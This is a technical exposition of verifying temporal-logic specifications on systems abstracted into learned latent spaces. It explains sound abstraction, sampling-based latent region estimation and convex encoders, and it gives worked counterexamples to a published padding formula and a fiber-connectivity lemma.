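# Preserving temporal specifications when systems are abstracted into learned latent representations

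## Systems, temporal specifications and sound abstraction

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement on every possible run, whereas testing checks only some runs. It works best on systems with few variables. A robot whose neural-network controller reads a laser scanner has many, because the proof has to account for every scanner reading as well as the robot's position. Some researchers therefore compress the state with a learned function, called an encoder, and carry out the proof on the compressed state, which may have only two coordinates. But the robot's requirement is still defined in terms of walls and a destination, and a proof about the learned coordinates applies to these only if the compression meets certain conditions. Those conditions come largely from an older theory of abstraction for computer programs.

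### Systems and trajectories

A discrete-time system has a state x, which is a list of n numbers, and a rule f that produces the next state from the present one:

x(k+1) = f(x(k)), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The set of all possible x is the original state space. A trajectory is the infinite sequence x(0), x(1), x(2), … that the rule generates from a starting state. For systems that allow several next states, a transition relation, which is a list of permitted moves, replaces f. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) defined a system as a set of states, a transition relation and an initial state, and noted that the definition covers robots and biological systems as long as they evolve in discrete steps.

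The state has to contain everything that determines the next step. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, study a robot that moves in a plane and steers by 24 range readings. Its state consists of 26 numbers, the two position coordinates and the 24 readings. They treat f as unknown, so their method uses only sample pairs of a state and its successor.

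A simple example is a system whose state x = (x1, x2) lies in the unit square. Each step multiplies x1 by 0.5 and x2 by 0.8. The trajectory from (1, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.8) and (0.25, 0.64), and every trajectory approaches (0, 0), with x1 converging faster than x2.

Requirements usually concern regions rather than exact states. In the small system, let the unsafe region be the square where both coordinates lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the goal the square where both are at most 0.2. Each region gives an atomic proposition, a basic statement that is true or false of a single state, such as "x lies in the goal". A labeling function L assigns to each state the set of propositions true there, so L(0.5, 0.5) = {unsafe} and L(0.9, 0.1) is empty. Applying L at every step turns a trajectory into a sequence of label sets, called its trace. The trajectory from (0.9, 0.6) passes through (0.45, 0.48)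 and enters the goal at step 5, so its trace is ∅, {unsafe}, ∅, ∅, ∅, {goal}, {goal}, and so on.

### Requirements on whole trajectories

Pnueli was thinking of programs such as operating systems, which are not supposed to halt and so have no final output to check. Their correctness has to be a property of the whole run. He singled out two kinds of property: invariance, where something holds throughout the run, and eventuality, where one situation guarantees that another will follow, as when a system eventually grants every request.

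Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a compact language for such properties. Its formulas combine atomic propositions with "and", "or", "not" and a few operators about time. With the definitions that Katoen (2019), in *Model Checking*, gives in a lecture course on the subject, the main ones are:

- ◯φ, "next": φ holds from the next step on the trace.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds at some step j ≥ 0, and φ holds at every step before j.
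- ◇φ, "eventually": φ holds at some step, now or later. It abbreviates true U φ.
- □φ, "always": φ holds at every step. It abbreviates ¬◇¬φ.

In Katoen's traffic light examples, □(red → ¬◯green) forbids the light from changing directly from red to green, and □(red → ◇green) requires every red light to be followed eventually by a green one. The until operator, φ U ψ, is stricter than the everyday word because it requires ψ to happen eventually.

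A system satisfies φ only if all of its trajectories do. Katoen points out that a system can therefore fail both φ and ¬φ if one trajectory satisfies φ and another violates it.

Much of the work on learned latent spaces considers only reach-avoid specifications. Given a domain X, a goal region and some unsafe regions, such a specification requires that x(i) be in the goal at some step i, and that the state be in X and outside the unsafe regions at every earlier step. In LTL this is (in X ∧ ¬unsafe) U goal, which does not constrain the state after step i. Reed and colleagues argue that the restriction loses no generality, because richer LTL formulas reduce to reach-avoid on an extended state that also records how far the formula has progressed.

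The verification problem is then to find the starting states from which φ is certain to hold. For the two-variable system, this can be solved exactly. Every trajectory reaches the goal, so φ fails only when a trajectory visits the unsafe square. This happens if the trajectory starts in the square, or if it starts in the rectangle with x1 between 0.8 and 1 and x2 between 0.5 and 0.75 and lands in the square after one step. No trajectory reaches the square later than that, because x1 would have to be at least 1.6 two steps earlier, which is outside the domain. The two regions cover 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 of the unit square, and φ holds from the remaining 91%.

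### Why a grid stops working

Infinitely many states can't be checked one at a time, so the usual method divides the state space into a grid of cells. It draws an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first moves into the second. A graph-search program called a model checker then finds which cells satisfy φ.

With 100 cells per dimension, a two-dimensional grid has 100² = 10,000 cells, and a 26-dimensional grid has 100²⁶ = 10⁵². A computer that processed a billion cells a second would need about 10⁴³ seconds to process the larger grid, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Using two cells per dimension would reduce the count to about 67 million, but each cell would then span half the range of every variable.

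We can rarely prove anything with cells that wide. In the two-variable system, x2 = 0.9 moves to 0.72, which is still in the upper half of the range, so the graph has an arrow from the upper cell to itself. A path in the graph can follow this arrow forever and never reach the goal, although no real trajectory does that. Reed and colleagues had the same difficulty when they put a coarse grid on a six-dimensional system. The computation ran for 3,064 seconds, longer than their whole latent-space procedure took. It confirmed that trajectories stay in the domain, but the only states it proved could reach the goal were those already in it. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, identifies the growth in the number of states as the main weakness of the approach, and observes that current algorithms build either small models slowly or large ones quickly.

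### Abstraction and the simulation relation

The grid is one case of abstraction, the replacement of a system by a simpler model that merges many states into one. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, developed the theory for finite programs. They use a function h to map each program state to an abstract state. If the program can move from s to s′, the abstract model must have a transition from h(s) to h(s′), and if the program can start in s, the model must be able to start in h(s). The model may also have extra transitions. With this method they verified a circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

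One of their examples shows how much information an abstraction can safely discard. To check a 16-bit multiplier, they replaced one factor and the product by their remainders modulo m, for m = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. The remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of its factors, so the abstract model can still carry out the calculation. Together, the five remainders determine the answer, because no two moduli share a common factor and their product is 110,880, more than the 65,536 values that 16 bits can hold. The check took just under 30 minutes, whereas a direct check had proved impractical. But a multiplier that always reported an overflow would also have passed, so they used a second abstraction, which kept only the approximate size of each number, to rule that out.

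For continuous systems it is more convenient to state the conditions as a relation between original states x and abstract states q. It is a simulation relation if:

1. every permitted starting state x(0) is related to some abstract starting state q(0);
2. whenever x is related to q and x moves to x′, the model has an arrow from q to some q′ related to x′;
3. whenever x is related to q, every label on q is true of x.

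The label condition requires every label of q to be true of x, but q may lack a label that is true of x. Missing labels are harmless once the formula contains no negations, and a standard rewriting removes them. Katoen explains that every LTL formula has an equivalent of comparable length in which "not" appears only directly before atomic propositions. "Not unsafe" can then be replaced by a separate label, such as "clear", which an abstract state carries only if every related original state is outside the unsafe region. Making more labels true cannot cause a satisfied formula to be violated after this rewriting.

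The main theorem now has a short proof. Suppose every path of the abstract model from q(0) satisfies φ, and let x(0), x(1), x(2), … be a trajectory whose initial state x(0) is related to q(0). By condition 2, there is an arrow from q(0) to some q(1) related to x(1), then an arrow from q(1) to some q(2) related to x(2), and so on without end. The states q(0), q(1), q(2), … form a path of the model, so this path satisfies φ. By condition 3, every label on q(k) is true of x(k), so the trace of the trajectory contains all the labels on the path and possibly more. The trajectory therefore satisfies φ as well.

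A model with this property is a sound abstraction, meaning that every specification proved on the model also holds for the original system. Reed and colleagues use the contrapositive of this argument to prove their correctness theorem. If a trajectory violated φ, a matching path in the model would also violate φ. Their conclusion holds with confidence 1 − δ, where δ = 10⁻⁵ in the experiments, because they locate the regions in latent space by random sampling.

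If some abstract path violates φ, the theorem does not establish whether the original system does too. The path may exist only because the abstraction merged states, like the one that circles forever in the upper half of the grid.

The guarantee also covers only claims about all paths. Clarke and colleagues used a richer logic, CTL*, whose formulas can express "on every path" or "on some path", and proved that truth carries over from the model to the program for formulas that use only "on every path". LTL requirements are of this kind because they apply to all trajectories. Claims that a path exists can fail to carry over. Take a program with states a and b, where a only returns to itself and b moves to the goal. If a and b are merged, the merged state has an arrow to the goal, so the goal appears reachable from a when it is not. Clarke and colleagues give freedom from deadlock as a practical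 case. Establishing it on the abstract model requires proving the stronger statement that the system will make progress, not just that it might. One of them adds in a footnote that this stronger property is what people really want anyway.

Some abstractions do preserve existence claims. If all merged states behave alike, the abstract model has no superfluous arrows or starting states, and every CTL* formula has the same truth value in it as in the original system. Clarke and colleagues found that this condition generally leaves very little room for simplification. *Abstraction and Abstraction Refinement*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Model Checking*, describes another method, modal transition systems, which have one set of arrows for moves the system may be able to make and another for moves it certainly can. Reach-avoid verification under a fixed controller needs neither method, because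 it checks a claim about every trajectory.

### Encoders, fibers and what a proof has to establish

Clarke and colleagues let the user choose h, who could pick remainders because they suit multiplication. Latent-space verification instead uses a learned map, the encoder E, which is usually a neural network and sends a state x to a latent value z = E(x). The values z form the latent space. The encoder is often one half of an autoencoder, whose other half, the decoder, is trained to reconstruct x from z. Reed and colleagues compress the 26 numbers describing their robot's state to two, which brings a grid of 100 cells per dimension back to 10,000 cells. A state x is related to a latent cell q when E(x) lies in q.

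For the two-variable system, let the encoder be the sum, E(x) = x1 + x2. The latent space is the interval from 0 to 2.

The fiber of z is the set of original states that the encoder sends to z. Here it is the part of the line x1 + x2 = z inside the unit square. The fiber of 1.5 contains (0.9, 0.6), whose trajectory hits the unsafe square after one step, and (0.6, 0.9), whose trajectory reaches the goal safely. Since both states have the same latent value, analysis in the latent space cannot distinguish them, and a sound method has to leave the specification unproved at 1.5.

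Another quantity says how strongly an encoder can stretch distances. The Lipschitz constant of E is the smallest number K for which

‖E(x) − E(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

The Lipschitz constant of the sum is √2, about 1.41. When someone encodes sample points from a region, the constant limits how far the latent values of the points in between can differ from those of the samples. It does not guarantee that points with similar latent values are close together. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie at opposite corners of the square and have the same latent value.

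To apply the soundness theorem to a learned encoder, one has to show that the latent labels are true. The fiber of 1 contains the unsafe state (0.5, 0.5) and the harmless state (0.9, 0.1), so a sound labeling must treat 1 as unsafe. The goal label, by contrast, requires every state in the fiber to be in the goal. The fiber of 0.3 contains (0.15, 0.15), which is in the goal, and (0.3, 0), which is not, so 0.3 must not count as goal. A labeling that treated 1 as safe or 0.3 as goal could produce a "proof" of something false.

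The latent motion must also cover the true motion. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the fiber of 1, but the first moves to a state with sum 0.5 and the second to one with sum 0.8. A latent model that predicted only 0.65 would miss both. The model must allow for the whole range of successors or have a proven error bound. Training an encoder to reconstruct its input well guarantees neither correct labels nor correct motion, because the training does not inherently account for where the unsafe region ends.

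The last step is to translate the result back to original states. A proof about a latent cell q covers the states x in the domain with E(x) in q. Checking a single state only requires computing E(x) and looking up its cell, but describing the whole set of such states is harder because it means inverting a neural network. Reed and colleagues report the percentage of latent volume their method verifies, but equal shares of latent volume can correspond to very different shares of the original space. With the sum encoder, for example, the latent values from 0.9 to 1.1 and from 1.8 to 2 each make up a tenth of the latent interval, but correspond to 19% and 2% of the unit square.

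## Carrying regions and formulas into the latent space

The goal and each unsafe region of a reach-avoid specification need a counterpart in the latent space. The obvious counterpart of a region r is its image, the set of latent values of all its states:

E(r) = {E(x) : x in r}.

An unsafe region r can be replaced by its image E(r) because every state in r has a latent value in E(r), so a trajectory whose latent value stays outside E(r) also stays outside r. In the two-variable system, where E(x) = x1 + x2, both coordinates of an unsafe state lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the image is the interval [0.8, 1.2]. This interval over-approximates the unsafe region, since the states with latent values in it form a diagonal strip covering 36% of the unit square, while the unsafe square covers only 4%. The extra area can stop the method from proving that some safe trajectories are safe, but it can't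 make a proof false.

A proof can be wrong if it uses the goal's image as the latent goal. In the goal square, both coordinates are at most 0.2, so its image is [0, 0.4]. Suppose the requirement is ◯goal, meaning the system must be in the goal after one step, and the system starts at (0.5, 0). It moves to (0.25, 0), whose latent value of 0.25 lies well inside [0, 0.4]. Such a proof would count this start as meeting the requirement, even though the new state is outside the goal because its first coordinate is more than 0.2.

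To find the latent values whose whole fiber lies in the goal, one can encode every state outside the goal and remove the resulting values from the latent space. In the unit square, the states outside the goal have at least one coordinate above 0.2, and their latent values fill the interval (0.2, 2]. That leaves [0, 0.2] as the sound latent goal. The states that map into it form a triangle with half the area of the goal square.

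The same rule works for any set S in which the state is supposed to be. With X as the domain, the sound latent version of S is

Z(S) = E(X) \ E(X \ S),

the complement of the image of the complement. A value z belongs to E(X \ S) exactly when some state outside S has the latent value z, so Z(S) consists of the values whose fibers lie entirely in S. No larger set is sound, since any further value would bring in a state outside S. If S is the set of safe states, Z(S) is the latent safe set, which in the example is everything from 0 to 2 except [0.8, 1.2]. Encoding the safe states directly would have given the whole interval from 0 to 2, because every fiber that crosses the unsafe square also contains safe states.

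How much precision this loses depends on how the fibers cut through the region. If the goal were the central square, Z(goal) would be empty, because every line x1 + x2 = z that crosses the square also leaves it. No analysis of the latent motion could then prove arrival. With the actual regions, even exact knowledge of the latent motion would let us prove the reach-avoid specification only for starting values below 0.8, because every value above 1.2 has a possible path into [0.8, 1.2]. Starting values below 0.8 cover 32% of the unit square, but the specification holds from 91% of it.

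### Finding the latent regions from samples

The image of a region under a sum is easy to write down. Under a neural network with several layers it generally isn't, so Reed and colleagues estimate it from samples. They take each region to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and proceed as follows:

1. Draw N random states from the region.
2. Encode each of them.
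3. Take the convex hull of the encoded points, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all.
4. Inflate the hull by a distance ε in every direction.

*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) introduces this method and calls it ε-RandUP. The fourth step is needed because random samples almost never include the most extreme states, so the hull alone tends to be slightly too small. *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (Lew and Pavone, 2020) presents an earlier version without this step, and proves only that the hull converges to the right set as the number of samples goes to infinity.

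In the two-variable system, the hull is the interval from the smallest encoded sample to the largest. With 1,000 samples from the unsafe square and ε = 0.03, the inflated interval misses part of [0.8, 1.2] only if no sample has a sum below 0.83 or none has a sum above 1.17. The chance of that is about 1 in 40,000.

For the goal, Reed and colleagues take the hull of the encoded goal samples without inflating it, then cut away the inflated images of all the states outside the goal. They first split those outside states into convex pieces, because a single hull around all of them could cover the goal. For example, if the goal is in the middle of a room and the encoder roughly preserves positions, the other states encode to a ring, and the hull of a ring includes its middle. In the two-variable system, two rectangles are enough, one with x1 above 0.2 and one with x1 at most 0.2 and x2 above 0.2.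 Their images run from 0.2 to 2 and from 0.2 to 1.2, and inflating them by 0.03 shrinks the latent goal to roughly [0, 0.17]. With K pieces, each gets a failure probability of δ/K, which keeps the total at δ.

The method inflates only the sets that are cut away or marked unsafe, since those are where an error could produce a false proof. If the uninflated hull of the goal samples is too small, the method proves less. The hull may also contain latent values that no state maps to. These values don't affect soundness, because a claim about them applies to no states, but they can distort percentages of latent volume.

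Like the goal, the domain X has to be carried into the latent space, since leaving X counts as a failure and must be detectable from the latent value. Reed and colleagues assume that they know the reachable domain, which consists of X and every state the system can move to from X in one step. One step is enough because the first exit from X is already a failure. They remove the inflated images of the states outside X from the latent domain and treat everything outside the latent domain as unsafe. Since f is unknown, the reachable domain has to come from other knowledge, such as physical limits. The estimate can be too large without losing soundness, but not too small. In all their experiments they set the reachable domain equal to X, which assumes that no trajectory ever leaves X. For their three-variable test system, this follows from the equations, which rotate two of the variables and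 shrink all three by 30% at each step. For the robot, it would have to follow from the walls or from the behavior of its neural-network controller.

Finally, they lay a grid over the latent domain. They label a cell unsafe if it touches an inflated unsafe region, and label it a goal cell only if it lies entirely inside the latent goal.

One of their experiments indicates how conservative this approach is. In a six-variable system with one obstacle, they simulated trajectories from the latent cells that the verification had marked "no". Roughly 40% hit the obstacle, and the rest reached the goal safely.

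### From regions to formulas

A reach-avoid specification needs only a "safe" region and a "goal" region, but a general LTL formula can mention any number of regions and place negations anywhere. Reed and colleagues already handled such formulas in the first version of their paper, posted in December 2025 as *Scalable Formal Verification via Autoencoder Latent Space Abstraction*, and the 2026 revision covers them in an appendix.

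They begin with the rewriting that Katoen describes, whose result is called negation normal form. The main rules for moving each "not" inward are:

- ¬(φ ∧ ψ) becomes ¬φ ∨ ¬ψ.
- ¬◯φ becomes ◯¬φ.
- ¬◇φ becomes □¬φ, and ¬□φ becomes ◇¬φ.
- ¬(φ U ψ) becomes ¬φ R ¬ψ.

The last rule uses another operator, "release". The formula φ R ψ requires ψ to hold up to and including the first step at which φ holds, or forever if φ never does. For example, the rule turns ¬(¬goal U unsafe), the requirement never to hit the unsafe region before reaching the goal, into goal R ¬unsafe.

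The label "clear" replaces the remaining negation, which gives goal R clear. Reed and colleagues add a second proposition of this kind for every region and treat it as unrelated to the first. Each proposition then gets its own latent set from the rule for Z(S). For the two-variable system the exact sets are:

| Proposition | States where it is true | Latent values that carry the label |
|---|---|---|
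| unsafe | both coordinates from 0.4 to 0.6 | none |
| clear | all other states | below 0.8 or above 1.2 |
| goal | both coordinates at most 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| not-goal | all other states | above 0.4 |

Some latent values carry neither label of a pair such as "goal" and "not-goal". The value 0.3 carries neither because its fiber contains states of both kinds. The formula "goal or not-goal" is true of every state, but the latent labels are not enough to prove it at 0.3.

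Reed and colleagues prove as a lemma that the construction does satisfy the label condition of a simulation relation. A cell carries a label only if it lies outside the inflated image of the states where the label is false. If the image is inflated enough, no state where the label is false can map into the cell.

The lemma's stated confidence is (1 − δ) to the power |AP| − |L(x)|, where |AP| is the number of propositions after doubling and |L(x)| is the number true of x. The exponent counts only false propositions because only those can be wrongly attached to x. With l regions there are 2l propositions, of which exactly l are true of any state, so the exponent is l. But a trajectory passes through many states, and different propositions are false at different ones. A guarantee for all states at once therefore needs all 2l images to be large enough, which makes the exponent 2l if the samples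 for each image are independent. With ten regions and δ = 10⁻⁵, this lowers the confidence from 99.99% to 99.98%, which hardly matters in practice.

The 99.99% refers to the drawing of the samples, which is the only random event and happens once, when someone builds the latent regions. If the draw was good, the labels are right for every state and every trajectory, but if it was bad, some of the resulting proofs may be false, and they stay false however often the system runs. So 99.99% is not the chance that a particular run of the robot is safe. It also doesn't cover errors in the learned model of the latent motion, which need a separate bound.

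### How much padding the samples justify

All of this relies on ε being large enough for the stated δ. The theorem that Lew and colleagues prove makes the connection. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the encoder, and suppose that D balls of radius ε/(2L) cover the boundary of the region. Let Λ be the smallest probability, over all boundary states, that one random sample lands within ε/(2L) of that state. Then the inflated hull contains the image with probability at least

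1 − D(1 − Λ)^N.

The probability that all N samples miss the neighborhood of a given state is at most (1 − Λ)^N, so the probability that they miss at least one of the D neighborhoods is at most D(1 − Λ)^N. If every neighborhood contains a sample, then every boundary state is within ε/L of a sample, and their encodings are within ε of each other. The theorem also requires the boundary of the image to come from the boundary of the region. Lew and colleagues note that where this fails, one can cover the whole region instead.

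They illustrate the theorem by sampling the edge of a square with sides of 0.5, taking L = 1 and ε = 0.02. The perimeter is 2, so 100 balls of radius 0.01 cover it, and each sample has at least a 1% chance of landing in the neighborhood of any given point. With 1,400 samples, the failure probability is at most 100 × 0.99¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.00008.

Those samples lie on a one-dimensional edge. In a higher-dimensional region, a small ball takes up a much smaller share of the volume. If samples are drawn uniformly from a unit ball in n dimensions, a ball of radius ε/(2L) inside it takes up (ε/(2L))ⁿ of the volume, and Λ shrinks accordingly.

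The formula that Reed and colleagues derive from the theorem doesn't reflect this. With n for the number of original dimensions, m for the number of latent dimensions and v(k) for the volume of the k-dimensional unit ball, they set

ε = L · [ v(n) / (N · v(m)) · ln((4L√n)ⁿ / δ) ]^(1/m).

For the robot, n = 26 and m = 2. With the 500,000 samples they used, L = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives ε ≈ 0.00016. The exponent 1/m makes this a square root. But Λ is a share of the sampled region, and if that region has 26 dimensions the root should be the 26th:

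ε = 2L · [ (1/N) · ln((4L√n)ⁿ / δ) ]^(1/n) ≈ 1.4.

A more careful version of the theorem, which accounts for the part of a ball around a boundary state that lies outside the region, gives about 1.7. The formula also omits a factor of 1/ε from the covering number, but this changes little because the factor is inside a logarithm. The mix-up may come from notation, since Lew and colleagues write p for the dimension of the sampled region, while Reed and colleagues use the subscript p for the latent dimension.

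A padding of 1.4 is useless, because if L = 1 and the region is a unit ball, encoding only the center and inflating that point by 1 is certain to cover the image. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 10³⁶ samples.

A simple encoder shows that 0.00016 is inadequate, so the problem is not just a pessimistic theorem. The encoder keeps the first two of the 26 coordinates and drops the others. It is linear, its Lipschitz constant is 1, and it maps the unit ball to a disc of radius 1. A uniform sample from the ball lands more than a distance r from the center of the disc with probability (1 − r²)¹³. For r = 0.9 this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the chance that any of 500,000 samples lands that far out is only 0.02%. The outermost sample typically reaches about 0.8. The hull therefore almost always falls short of the edge by more than 0.1, which is over 600 times the padding from the formula, even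 though the formula is supposed to succeed with probability 99.999%. It fails because samples that are uniform in the original region are far from uniform once encoded. They thin out toward the edge of the image, where samples are needed for the hull to cover it.

### Sampling only feasible states

In the robot experiment, however, Reed and colleagues sampled only physically possible states, rather than sampling the 26-dimensional region uniformly. In a room with fixed obstacles, the robot's position determines all 24 range readings, so the feasible states form a two-dimensional surface inside the 26-dimensional space. On a smooth surface like this, the chance of sampling within a given distance of a state shrinks only with the square of that distance, so a square root is correct here.

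If the positions fill a unit disc and the latent value changes by at most 1 per unit of movement, the theorem gives ε ≈ 0.017 for 500,000 samples. That is a hundred times what the formula gives, but small enough to be useful. The six-variable test system has three underlying variables, and for a three-dimensional surface ε would be about 0.09 under the same assumptions.

Feasibility also helps by removing states from the fibers. If a system's two variables were always equal, each latent value of the sum encoder would come from a single state, and the whole image [0, 0.4] would be a sound latent goal.

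The robot's range readings jump when it crosses the line at which a beam just clears the corner of an obstacle, from the distance of the obstacle to that of whatever stands behind it. Reed and colleagues mention these discontinuities when they discuss the robot's dynamics. The jumps break the surface into separate sheets, and the latent value can jump from one sheet to the next, so no constant limits how fast it changes with position. The theorem still applies if one measures distances between full states, but it then needs a lower limit on the chance of sampling near every feasible state, including those on very small sheets. A sheet that corresponds to a hundred-thousandth of the floor area receives five of the 500,000 samples on average and has a 0.7% chance of receiving none, which is far above δ = 10⁻⁵. If it receives none and its latent values lie outside the hull of the others, the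 inflated region misses them.

L was set to 1 here for convenience. The required padding grows at least in proportion to L, and a trained network requires computing an upper bound on L.

So physical constraints can make the bound work when the feasible states form a smooth, low-dimensional surface. For the robot, the published formula doesn't establish the stated 99.99% confidence. The latent regions may well still be right, since half a million samples cover a two-dimensional floor densely, but justifying the confidence figure requires an argument about the geometry of the sheets.

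### Bounds without sampling

Deterministic bound propagation avoids the problem. It takes a box of states and computes, layer by layer, bounds on the network's values that hold everywhere in the box. The bounds on the last layer are therefore guaranteed to contain the box's image. Reed and colleagues mention this method but don't use it because they consider it much less efficient.

Lew and colleagues compared the two approaches on a two-variable system controlled by a small network with two layers of five neurons. The deterministic method's bounds always contained the true set, but tightening them required splitting the starting box into pieces, 16 in one case, which took a lot of computation. The bounds also grew looser with each time step. For larger networks, *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* attributes part of the difficulty to memory, and *Fully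 Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* says existing methods do not yet scale well enough for practical problems under strict time limits.

Mapping regions into a latent space is easier than most of these tasks. It takes one pass through the encoder, so errors don't build up over time steps, and it happens once, before verification begins. The robot's encoder has only about 700,000 weights.

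The encoder is also convex, and a convex function reaches its maximum over a box at one of the corners. A 26-dimensional box has 2²⁶ corners, about 67 million, so finding the exact maximum of each latent coordinate would take about 134 times as many evaluations as the sampling did. Finding the minimum is an ordinary convex optimization problem. However, the resulting latent region would probably be far too large, because a box that allows every combination of 24 readings consists mostly of impossible states.

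It might be better to divide the floor into small patches, work out the range of each reading over each patch, and propagate the resulting boxes one at a time. Where a reading jumps, its range would include the values on both sides of the jump.

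## Restricting and training the encoder

The sampling method for carrying regions into the latent space works with any encoder that has a known Lipschitz constant, but Reed and colleagues limit their encoder to a special kind of neural network. They do this to try to ensure that every fiber is connected, meaning it is a single piece. Their proof that the network ensures this has a gap, but most of the method's guarantees don't need connected fibers. Training also matters, because an encoder can meet all the architectural restrictions and still map the whole domain to almost a single point.

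### Folding

An encoder folds the state space when it maps separate regions to the same latent values. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) introduces this idea and treats each layer of a network as a folding step. For example, taking the absolute value of both coordinates folds the plane twice and lays its four quadrants on top of one another. Later layers then compute the same output for matching points in all four quadrants.

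Reed and colleagues warn that folding happens easily with the common activation function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If a layer computes negative values for two separate sets of states, ReLU sends both sets to zero. ReLU networks can also fold states together at other values. With r(t) = max(t, 0), for example, the output of the following one-variable network has two separate peaks:

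E(x) = r(x) − 2r(x − 1) + 2r(x − 2) − 2r(x − 3).

As x goes from 0 to 4, the encoder's output rises to 1 at x = 1, falls to 0, rises to 1 again at x = 3 and falls back to 0. The latent values above 0.9 come from two intervals, one around x = 1 and one around x = 3. If the first interval is the goal and the second is an obstacle, no latent value can be labeled as the goal. The latent motion also becomes harder to describe, because states in the two intervals may move to different places.

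### Convex networks with extra constraints

To limit folding, Reed and colleagues start from input-convex networks, which Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, introduced for a different purpose. They wanted networks whose output is easy to minimize over the input. If a₁, a₂, … are the outputs of successive layers and g is the activation function, the network computes

a₁ = g(W₁x + b₁), aᵢ₊₁ = g(Uᵢaᵢ + Vᵢx + bᵢ).

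The output is a convex function of x if all entries of the matrices Uᵢ are non-negative and g is convex and non-decreasing. This holds because a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is a convex, non-decreasing function of a convex function. The first-layer weights W₁ and the weights Vᵢ of the skip connections, which feed the input directly into later layers, may have any sign. An ordinary network does not need skip connections because its hidden layers can pass the input along unchanged, but non-negative weights make this difficult.

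The two-peak network isn't input-convex, because it has negative weights after the first layer. No input-convex network could reproduce it either, because a convex function of one variable can't rise and then fall.

Reed and colleagues use one convex output per latent coordinate and add three constraints:

- The activation function is strictly increasing. They use softplus, s(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ), a smooth relative of ReLU.
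- The first layer and all skip connections are injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Each therefore needs at least as many outputs as there are state variables.
- Every weight matrix has full rank, so none of them loses more dimensions than its shape requires.

For the robot, the layers have 1,024, 512, 256, 128 and 2 outputs, and a skip connection joins at the 512-output layer. Reed and colleagues call this design a "connected input-connected output" network and state in a lemma that all its fibers are connected. If the system's rule f is continuous, the possible latent successors of any latent value also form a connected set, because continuous functions map connected sets to connected sets. With one latent coordinate, the successors would fill an interval.

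### Testing the lemma

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to test the claim:

E(x) = s(x) + s(−x).

The first layer sends x to (x, −x), which is injective and has full rank. The activation is softplus, and the output weights, 1 and 1, are non-negative and form a full-rank matrix. The network has no skip connections, so any conditions on them hold trivially. But E(x) = E(−x). Only the states 1 and −1 have the latent value 1.627, so its fiber consists of two separate points and the lemma is false as stated.

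The fold comes from adding a softplus unit that rises with x to one that falls, not from softplus itself. An injective skip connection is not enough to prevent it. For example, s(x) + s(−x) + 0.5x still falls until about x = −1.1 and then rises.

The proof in the December 2025 version of the paper wrongly treats the set of hidden-layer outputs as convex. In this example, the outputs (s(x), s(−x)) trace a curve in the plane. The line on which the two numbers add up to 1.627 crosses the curve at (1.313, 0.313) and (0.313, 1.313).

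At the end of their proof, Reed and colleagues mention another condition, which they describe as simple to check. The rank of the encoder's Jacobian, its matrix of partial derivatives, should equal the number of latent coordinates. The test network fails this condition because its derivative is zero at x = 0. For a smooth function of one variable, the condition rules out folding, because a derivative that is never zero can't change sign, so the function always rises or always falls. The lemma therefore needs the rank condition, or something like it, as an assumption. But the condition is stricter than necessary. The function s(x1) + s(−x1) + s(x2) + s(−x2) violates it at (0, 0), yet all its fibers are connected, since they are closed curves around that point.

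The condition is also not simple to check, because it has to hold at every state. The test network fails at only one state, which random sampling would almost certainly miss.

With more variables, even the rank condition isn't enough. Take three state variables and two latent coordinates:

E(x1, x2, x3) = ( s(x1) + s(−x1) + s(x2), s(x2) + s(−x2) + s(x3) ).

This network also meets the listed constraints. The derivative of softplus is the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which is always positive. The Jacobian columns for x2 and x3 form a block with determinant σ(x2)σ(x3), so the rank is 2 everywhere. The states (3, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 0) share the latent value (3.79, 2.08). Any path between them must cross x1 = 0. Keeping the first latent coordinate at 3.79 there requires x2 to be about 2.31, but then the second coordinate is at least 2.50, not 2.08. The two states therefore can't be joined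 by a path within their fiber, so the fiber is disconnected.

Reed and colleagues justify the condition by calling the network a "proper submersion". A submersion is a smooth map whose Jacobian has full rank everywhere, and it is proper if the states that map into any closed and bounded set of latent values also form a closed and bounded set. By a standard theorem, neighboring fibers of such a map have the same shape, but they need not be connected.

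The theorem also doesn't apply when the encoder reduces the dimension, because no submersion from the whole state space onto a lower-dimensional space is proper. With one latent coordinate, for example, a bounded fiber would enclose a region in which the encoder has a maximum or minimum. The encoder's derivative would be zero at that point, so it wouldn't be a submersion.

### Fibers inside the domain

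Restricting the encoder to a closed and bounded domain makes it proper, but the domain's boundary can cut a connected fiber into separate pieces. An example is E(x1, x2) = s(x1) + s(−x1) + s(x2) on the strip where |x1| ≤ 1 and |x2| ≤ 0.1. Its Jacobian has full rank everywhere, and in the whole plane every fiber is a single arch. But the arch through (−1, 0) and (1, 0) rises to x2 = 0.43 at x1 = 0, which is above the strip, so only its two ends lie in the domain, and they are disconnected.

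For the robot, the relevant fibers are smaller still, because its feasible states form a two-dimensional surface in the 26-dimensional space. The latent space also has two dimensions, so a typical fiber meets this surface in isolated points. The feasible part of the fiber is therefore connected only if it contains a single state, and a proof about fibers in the full 26-dimensional space wouldn't show that it does.

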